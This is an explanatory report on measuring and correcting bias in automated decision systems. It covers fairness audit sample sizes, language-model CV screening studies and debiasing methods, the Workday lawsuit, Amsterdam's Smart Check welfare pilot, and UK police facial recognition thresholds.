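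Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning such checks. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap d in true positive rates, at the usual 5% significance level, the total number of patients in both groups must be about

n = [2.8 × (σ_A + σ_B) / d]², where σ = √[TPR × (1 − TPR) / p]

and p is the base rate in each group. The table applies this to a group A with a true positive rate of 80%.

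| Group B's true positive rate | Patients needed if 10% are ill | Patients needed if 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 68%, as in the mild-disease example | 4,100 | 41,000 |
| 75% | 21,800 | 218,000 |

These totals assume the most efficient split between the groups. In the smallest case, about 2,200 of the 4,100 patients must come from group B. If group B makes up 5% of patients at a hospital that scans 20,000 people a year, collecting enough group B patients will take more than two years. The hospital must also find out which patients were really ill, including those the model classified as healthy, whom doctors may never have examined again.

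Real audits often have too few patients to detect a fairness gap reliably. In the clinical risk benchmark described in *KAISEN* (2026), the median group had 308 patients. In simulations for that benchmark, the chance of detecting a five-point gap in equalised odds was only 9% with 500 patients per group, compared with 88% with 12,000. Large studies can have the same problem if the disease is rare. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancer cases. In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, each test set had only 9 to 13 diabetic patients over 50. Debiasing narrowed the age gap in three of five runs, widened it in one and left it unchanged in the other, so the results can't show whether the method worked.

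An audit that finds no significant gap is weak evidence of fairness. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and call a model fair only if the data rule out anything larger. They illustrate this with a limit based on the four-fifths rule, under which one group's rate must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the other's. To show this for true positive rates, an auditor would need about 3,100 patients if 10% had the disease, and about 30,700 if 1% did. These figures assume that the model really is equally accurate for both groups.

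Whether a classifier falls within the limit depends as much on which rate is compared as on the sample size. In the mild-disease example, the true positive rate is 68% in group B and 80% in group A, a ratio of 0.85, which is within the limit. But the corresponding miss rates are 32% and 20%, a ratio of 1.6, which is far outside it.

Hospitals can't yet rely on published studies to learn how well a radiology AI product works for each group of patients. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies reported both the number of patients and the product's performance for any group by sex, age or race, and only eight did so for race. They found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report performance by group. For one chest X-ray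 product, the average true positive rate was 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. From those two figures alone, a buyer can't rule out a rate as low as 66% for women.

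## Can language models that screen people be debiased?

An X-ray model does one job, which a hospital can test on local patients. A large language model, which is trained on an enormous amount of writing to continue text, can do many different jobs, depending on its instructions. An employer can turn one into a CV screener by writing a paragraph of instructions, and changing that paragraph makes a slightly different classifier. A fairness test of one version may therefore reveal little about the next.

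### How a language model screens a CV

The simplest way to screen people with a language model is to give it a job advertisement and a CV and ask for a yes or a no. The model computes a probability for each word that could come next. If the program always takes the most probable word, the answer is yes when "yes" is more probable than "no". The method therefore uses a score and a threshold, as other classifiers do, even though nobody has trained the model on the employer's past decisions. The vision-language models in NH-Fair answered questions about photographs in much the same way.

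Other screeners use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. The program converts the job advertisement and every CV, then ranks the CVs by how similar their numbers are to the advertisement's. If the employer interviews the top 10%, whether an applicant is interviewed depends on who else applied.

Researchers usually test for bias by taking one CV and changing only a detail that signals a group, such as a name, a pronoun, an age or a style of speech. Both versions have the same qualifications, so a difference in base rates can't explain a gap in how the model treats them. But the test doesn't measure whether the model can recognise a good candidate, so a screener that rejected everybody would pass.

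### Names, dialects and word lists

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models with real job descriptions and CVs. They added 80 names associated with Black men, Black women, white men or white women. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in 11.1%. Their later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), reports that Black men fared especially badly.

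*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which re-analyses the data, explains that these results are averages over many job descriptions. Gaps that favour white candidates for some jobs and Black candidates for others would partly cancel out in the averages.

Dialect can also be a clue to race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on short texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. In one set of texts, each tweet in African American English was paired with a standard English version that had the same meaning. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted these speakers in 68.7% of cases, compared with 62.1% for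 speakers of standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases, compared with 22.8%.

The researchers also tested other dialects and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the pattern. Courts don't decide cases on a single tweet, and most CVs are in standard English, so the result matters more for a screener that reads applicants' social media posts. The newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

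A model can also pass the usual bias tests and still make stereotyped choices. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, then gave it and seven other models lists of words and asked them to write one of two names after each. Suppose the names are Julia and Ben, and half the words concern weddings and half concern offices. The measure is

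bias = (Julia's wedding words / all Julia's words) + (Ben's office words / all Ben's words) − 1.

If a model assigns six wedding words and two office words to Julia, and one wedding word and five office words to Ben, the bias score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means complete association. In one test of race, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". Across the eight models, the researchers found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

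Bai and colleagues also tested decisions, because word associations alone don't deny anyone a job. The model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended which of them should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. GPT-4 more often chose the white candidate for the executive job. The models also tended to decide against older managers. These effects were weaker than the word associations, but a yes-or-no test could miss them entirely, because a model could recommend both candidates for an interview and still steer them towards different jobs.

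### Age in CVs that ChatGPT wrote and scored

Few tests measure age bias. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. On average, applicants given a woman's name in the prompt were 1.6 years younger and had 0.92 years less relevant experience than those given a man's name. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work.

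ChatGPT then scored each CV from 1 to 100. It gave older men the highest scores, but scored young women higher than young men. The researchers estimated that ten extra years of age added about 0.4 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, a very small difference that could still change the order of candidates with nearly equal scores.

Older applicants in the scoring stage also tended to have more experience, so the model may have been rewarding experience rather than age. Separating the two would require a paired test, in which researchers change an applicant's age but keep the work history the same. This is hard because a long work history itself reveals age.

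### The direction of the gap in newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They asked each model whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, yes or no.

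Only pairs with different answers affect the gap:

gap = (b − c) / n

Of the 24,024 pairs given to GPT-3.5, the oldest model, only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 and only the Black-named candidate did in 443, so white names had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment found an advantage of 1.6 points among human recruiters at large American companies.

The table shows six of the models. Gaps are in percentage points.

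| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names (weak evidence) | No clear gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women (weak evidence) |
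| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, two did so weakly, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and then moved closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but they compared the later models with only one earlier model. They also used one prompt, switched off the newer OpenAI models' reasoning, and did not vary age.

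A gap of a few percentage points matters more when few people are selected. In a well-known experiment with human employers, callbacks were so rare that a gap of 3.2 percentage points meant 50% more callbacks for applicants with white-sounding names.

A small gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points, but it gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. These figures imply that about 2,180 pairs favoured the Black-named candidate and 1,460 the white-named one. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since a model can react to any small change in a text. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) therefore included comparisons that swapped one white woman's name for another, switched letters, or replaced line breaks with spaces. Without such comparisons, a test can't show how many of the changed decisions were due to race.

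Comparing two named candidates can also miss the effect of having a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with nameless ones. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either. An employer who removed names from only some CVs could therefore create a new unfairness.

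Many screeners also use one prompt to summarise a CV and another to judge the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tested this setup with 320 first names from eight combinations of race and gender, and reported that name-related changes in the wording of summaries made hiring decisions less stable.

Not every recent result favours Black applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models rate job advertisements from the point of view of an imaginary job seeker. When the advertisements contained coded exclusionary language, the models gave the lowest ratings for Black job seekers, about 6.8 out of 10 for both women and men. These ratings may be a fair estimate of how such advertisements put people off, but they would still do harm if a job site used them to decide who sees which jobs.

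### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Early studies found that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed the result in a simple test, where four open models had racial gaps of less than about two points. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. Although the anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompt, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

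Commercial models had the same problem. When the prompt included a description of Meta, which owns Facebook, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for a few sentences of reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone in that test, the researchers replaced it with an older version. All the gaps favoured Black or female candidates. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but deleting them made little difference.

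Reading the model's reasoning did not expose the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signalled race or gender changed, and the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A recruiter who checked one explanation at a time would have seen a plausible reason for each rejection.

The gaps are in the same direction as in Gao and colleagues' results, but several times larger. An employer therefore can't rely on a published test that used a different prompt. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, and including them could change the results again.

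### Training on human feedback

Developers can also train a finished model further, usually by having people compare or rate its answers and then making the preferred kind of answer more likely. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which lacked this training, with GPT-3.5, which had it. They measured the favourability of the adjectives each model associated with African Americans, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt only quoted African American English, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance.

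A likely reason is that raters can easily object to an openly racist sentence, but a single "no" to a job applicant looks harmless. The bias shows only when somebody compares that answer with the one given to a matching applicant. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Training on matched pairs might work better, though a model trained on pairs with different names could still react to dialect or college. The evidence on feedback training also comes from only two old models, which may have differed in other ways.

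### Editing the model's internal activations

As a language model reads a CV, each of its layers produces its own representation of the text (the activations). Karvonen and Marks edited these numbers directly:

1. Give the model short made-up cases that signal different races, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by how much it usually varies. Rescaled to length 1, the result is a direction, u, that is associated with race.
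3. Find the position of each group's average along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a real CV, move every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They did the same for gender. Suppose the average position along u is 4 for white candidates and 2 for Black candidates. The edit moves every activation to the midpoint, 3, so one at 4.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2 moves up by 1. Simple projection, the method researchers first used to remove gender from word embeddings, would move both to 0, far from the model's normal values. When Karvonen and Marks tried setting the position to zero, some Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

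Moving activations to the midpoint cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned a historically Black college such as Morehouse or a mostly white one such as Emory. This result is encouraging because the directions came from made-up cases, not from CVs that mentioned colleges.

After debiasing, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 lost 3.7. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Neither result measures whether the edited model still picks the best candidates. To test that, researchers would need CVs from people whose later job performance they knew.

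An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't edit its activations, so only the developer could make this change. Like other linear edits, it may also leave some information about race or gender behind. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates, and only men and women. Age could be harder to remove, because employers need some of the information that reveals it, such as dates and years of experience.

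### Does reducing one bias worsen another?

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (November 2025), Chand, Baca and Ferrara reported much less encouraging results. They applied four debiasing methods to ten small open models, targeting one kind of stereotype at a time (race, gender, religion or profession), and then measured all four kinds.

They used StereoSet, a collection of short texts with possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, the model assigns probabilities to a stereotyped sentence (that the neighbour doesn't speak English), one that goes against the stereotype (that he is a teacher) and an irrelevant one about dogs. Let S be the percentage of examples in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable than the one that goes against it, and L the percentage in which at least one of these two is more probable than the irrelevant sentence.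 The overall score is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If debiasing lowers S to 55 and L to 80, the score is still 72, because the loss of coherence offsets the reduction in bias.

| Method | How it works | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score (S) fell |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Subtracts a bias direction at one layer | 35% |
| Activation patching | Subtracts it at the last five layers | 42.5% |
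| Prompt | Asks for unbiased answers and gives examples | 45% |
| BiasEdit | Changes some of the model's weights so that both sentences become equally probable | 72.5% |

BiasEdit had an advantage because it was trained on StereoSet examples, but its effects varied more than those of any other method, and in one case L fell by more than 20%.

The overall score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores for the other three kinds of bias got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks. Attempts to reduce racial bias lowered the average score for race by 1.7 points and the score for profession by 3.2. Chand and colleagues suggest that models store ideas about race, gender, religion and work in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the others. Some side effects were beneficial, however. The results for religion are based on only 78 examples.

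Two of these methods resemble Karvonen and Marks's edit but did much worse, possibly because of differences in the models and the edits. The models were smaller, with 1 to 7 billion parameters compared with 12 to 27 billion, and smaller models tended to lose more coherence. Chand and colleagues also calculated the direction at the final layer and used it at other layers, where it may not have represented the same thing, while Karvonen and Marks calculated a separate direction for every layer. Chand and colleagues subtracted the whole component along that direction, the approach that damaged Gemma-3, instead of moving activations to a midpoint as Karvonen and Marks did.

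The two studies also measured different things. A model's preference for a stereotyped sentence about a neighbour doesn't necessarily affect who gets an interview, and critics have questioned whether many StereoSet examples capture harmful bias at all. So Chand and colleagues' results don't show that debiasing a CV screener for race makes it less fair to women. But Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together and didn't measure age, religion or disability bias, so their edit could have had undetected side effects there. I would trust it for the race and gender gaps they tested, but would want the other biases tested before using it on applicants.

 

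### Mobley v. Workday

A US court is now considering whether screening software discriminates against real applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that software from Workday, which sells recruitment tools to employers, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026). *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the lawsuit claims the tools discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants. The proposed class claims also cover sex discrimination.

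So far, the court has ruled on whether the case may continue and who may join it. In May 2025 it preliminarily approved a collective age claim, which allowed other applicants to receive notice and join, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

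On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to reject broader class claims that could cover millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that employers make the decisions, that each employer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

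That last comparison is weak evidence for either side. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly describe rejections, whether or not the software caused them. A useful comparison would use the outcomes of all applicants, including those who were hired.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the company don't include it. This leaves a gap in the plaintiffs' case, but it is not evidence that the software treats older people fairly. Tests of language models can't fill the gap, because a result for ChatGPT or Llama doesn't show how the three disputed features rank a 55-year-old. Workday says two different companies built those features and trained them on different data. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

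## What happened when public bodies tried to correct bias in use?

Companies that sell screening software seldom publish the results of their attempts to correct bias, but two attempts by public bodies are better documented. Amsterdam retrained a classifier that selected welfare applications for investigation, then tested it on live cases in 2023. After learning that a national face search returned the wrong people far more often for some groups, UK police chiefs raised its match threshold in 2024, then reversed the change a month later.

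### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each new welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city built a classifier called Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and to be justified more often when it did. It also wanted to avoid repeating a recent scandal in which the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

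Smart Check computed a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's total assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register also mentions income and housing situation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which could have acted as proxies for ethnic background. If an application scored above 0.56, an employee checked whether it merited an investigation. A second employee then investigated, and a third made the decision.

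The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies several weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that staff had to interpret the label "investigation-worthy". More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries. The data also covered only people already selected for investigation, which is another example of the selective-labels problem.

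### Which applicants did the model treat worse?

Lighthouse Reports obtained the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |

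The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures also imply that the two groups have different base rates. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the innocent ones, so about 40% of the group were innocent and 60% warranted investigation. The same calculation gives a base rate of 47% for Dutch applicants. Because the base rates differ, the impossibility theorems rule out an imperfect classifier that equalises every measure.

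Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted each group to carry an equal share of the burden of needless investigations. It rejected the measure in the last row, which it saw as measuring the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people. A city can calculate the chosen measure by checking only the people the model flags, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people it did not flag were innocent.

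A model can pass the city's test and still be more likely to flag innocent non-Dutch applicants than innocent Dutch ones, a drawback the city's reasoning doesn't address. If the developers had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch one, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants, because only 40% of non-Dutch applicants in these data were innocent. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would have been about 1.3 times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent Dutch applicant.

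### The correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

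Amsterdam then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and among the other cases they did the reverse. Such reweighting aims at demographic parity, so it could affect the city's chosen measure only indirectly. Even so, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants in testing, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

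The developers had not corrected for sex, and the gap between men and women remained. Innocent full-time parents were already more likely than other innocent applicants to be flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Lighthouse Reports calls this last effect mathematically guaranteed, but that overstates the theorems, because a more accurate model could have narrowed several gaps at once.

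The project had opponents throughout. A council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting bias against migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off, and that this would be hard to detect.

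### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, so both gaps had reversed. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating.

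The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city roughly estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

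### Why did the bias change direction?

Nobody has established the cause. The most obvious possibility is overcorrection, since the developers had adjusted the model to make it less likely to flag people with non-Western nationalities. That could explain the result for nationality, but it doesn't explain the result for sex well, because the developers had not tried to correct for sex. Unless sex and nationality were closely linked among applicants, something else must have changed as well.

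The mismatch in base rates probably explains why the model flagged too many people. It had learned from files in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved that problem. But the mismatch does not explain the reversal, and could even have brought back the old bias against non-Dutch applicants. If the reweighted model wrongly flagged 14% of each group in data where 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applicants were innocent, its false positive rates were 35% and 26%. If 90% of both groups were innocent among live applicants, and these rates stayed the same, it would wrongly flag about 32% of non-Dutch applicants and 24% of Dutch ones.

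A more plausible explanation is a change in who applied or in their circumstances. Such a change could have shifted the error rates, as it did for the disease model that missed mild cases.

The reviewers may also have changed their standards. Staff decided whether each flag was right, so a difference in how strictly they judged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have looked like bias in the model. In the first test their verdicts had no consequences, but in the pilot they handled real cases. The pilot's gaps also resembled those in the caseworkers' own decisions. The city could have tested this hypothesis by asking a second reviewer to judge the same files without seeing the applicant's name, sex or nationality.

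Chance may also have played a part, and we can't tell from the 22% figure alone whether the gap was real. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the difference of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so it could be due to chance. Rates of 30% and 36.6% would give the same 22% figure, but the difference would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

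The audit data have other limits. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering, but the city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report. The totals covered one characteristic at a time, so the journalists couldn't test de Zwart's warning about migrant women. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no current results from caseworkers to compare with the model's.

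After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. De Zwart thinks the city should not be predicting wrongdoing at all, and suggested that it look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

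### Face searches in the UK Police National Database

UK police use the Police National Database to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones and doorbells. A program compares each picture with about 19 million custody photographs and returns possible matches. An operator reviews them and passes any likely match to an investigator. Cognitec supplies the algorithm, and police have used the current version since 2021.

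In 2022 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, tested the new version of the facial recognition technology. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that it returned seven times as many correct matches as the old version, but that false positives were more common for women than for men and performance varied by race. The ministry then commissioned a fuller study from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement.

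At one of the lower thresholds it tested, the laboratory found a false positive identification rate (the share of searches for people not in the database that return a wrong match) of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. NIST's tests had found gaps of a similar size between some groups, but police were already using the system the laboratory tested.

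The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the study describes the problem much more mildly. It states that at the setting police use, the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but gives no rates by group. It also reports that the algorithm found the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person was in the database. The Home Office and the police would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, so outsiders can't be sure that the 9.9% applies to everyday searches.

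### A threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold. Its internal documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, state that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and gender. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

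The police had a serious argument. A face search may provide the only lead in a rape or murder case, and a missed match can leave the offender free. A false lead should take only a few minutes of an operator's time, because policy requires officers to check a match and find other evidence before acting on it. The Home Office's *Police* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament from March, says that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches.

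Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and doubted that it would survive a legal challenge. He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time.

The strength of the police argument depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which the reported figures do not include. Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 that would have returned a possible match at the lower threshold returned none at the higher one. If 5% of those 420 would have led police to the right person, the change lost 21 identifications and spared officers 399 fruitless reviews, whereas at 50% it lost 210 identifications.

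Scottish figures suggest that many possible matches produce no identification. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%, in the Police National Database and a separate database of child abuse images. That is far below 56%. But the Scottish count depends on officers recording their successes, and it mixes two kinds of search, so it can't be used to work out how many useful matches the higher threshold excluded.

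The documents' claim that bias fell is also hard to interpret without each group's rates, because a stricter threshold can shrink the difference between those rates while increasing their ratio. Even so, innocent people in every group would have been less likely to appear in the results, and those in the worst-affected groups stood to benefit most.

### Who knew about the bias?

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers heard about the bias in October, the same month police chiefs went back to the old threshold. The Home Office gave this timeline in *Police* (2026), a written answer from January. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the findings only the week before they became public in December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing,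 given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, attributed the lack of known harm to luck rather than design. The absence of reports is weak evidence that no one was harmed, because people whom police question and release may never learn that a face search led to them. In January 2026, according to POST, this type of search was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man.

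### The replacement algorithm

The government has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, the French company whose software did well in NIST's tests of age estimation. The National Physical Laboratory tested it too, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of those tests reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. The *Summary* gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how large a difference the tests could have missed.

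The result also depends on the settings. Police could have used the old algorithm at a setting that greatly reduced its bias, but chose not to. The ministry plans to monitor the new system but lets the police decide whether to change the settings "as a matter of operational policy". If the fair setting produces too few leads, forces could ask for a lower one again.

Police were not yet using the new algorithm in March 2026. The minister told Parliament on 25 March that operational tests would take place "in the coming months" and would inform later decisions about a national rollout. The government had set aside £26 million for the new system. In November, inspectors still reported bias in the algorithm police used for searches.

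### The inspectors' findings

Ministers had asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. Its report came out on 11 November 2026 and covered searches of existing pictures but not live cameras. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew but did too little checking, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

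These findings weaken the case for the lower threshold. The police and the ministry had accepted a biased search on the grounds that trained people would catch its mistakes, but the inspectors found that this safeguard sometimes failed. Users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. A campaigner from Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs' council, said the police remained committed to using it ethically and proportionately.

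Police are also using the search more. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, gives the inspectorate's count as 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold went up in 2024. Police may have lowered the threshold further, or the two figures may count different things.

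A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised a new independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Given what happened in 2024, it matters a good deal whether that body will be able to overrule a chief constable on the threshold.

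### Why one system stopped and the other continued

The evidence of bias was much stronger in the UK than in Amsterdam, which stopped its program over a 22% difference between women and men that might have been due to chance. British police kept using a program that, at certain settings, returned the wrong person almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women.

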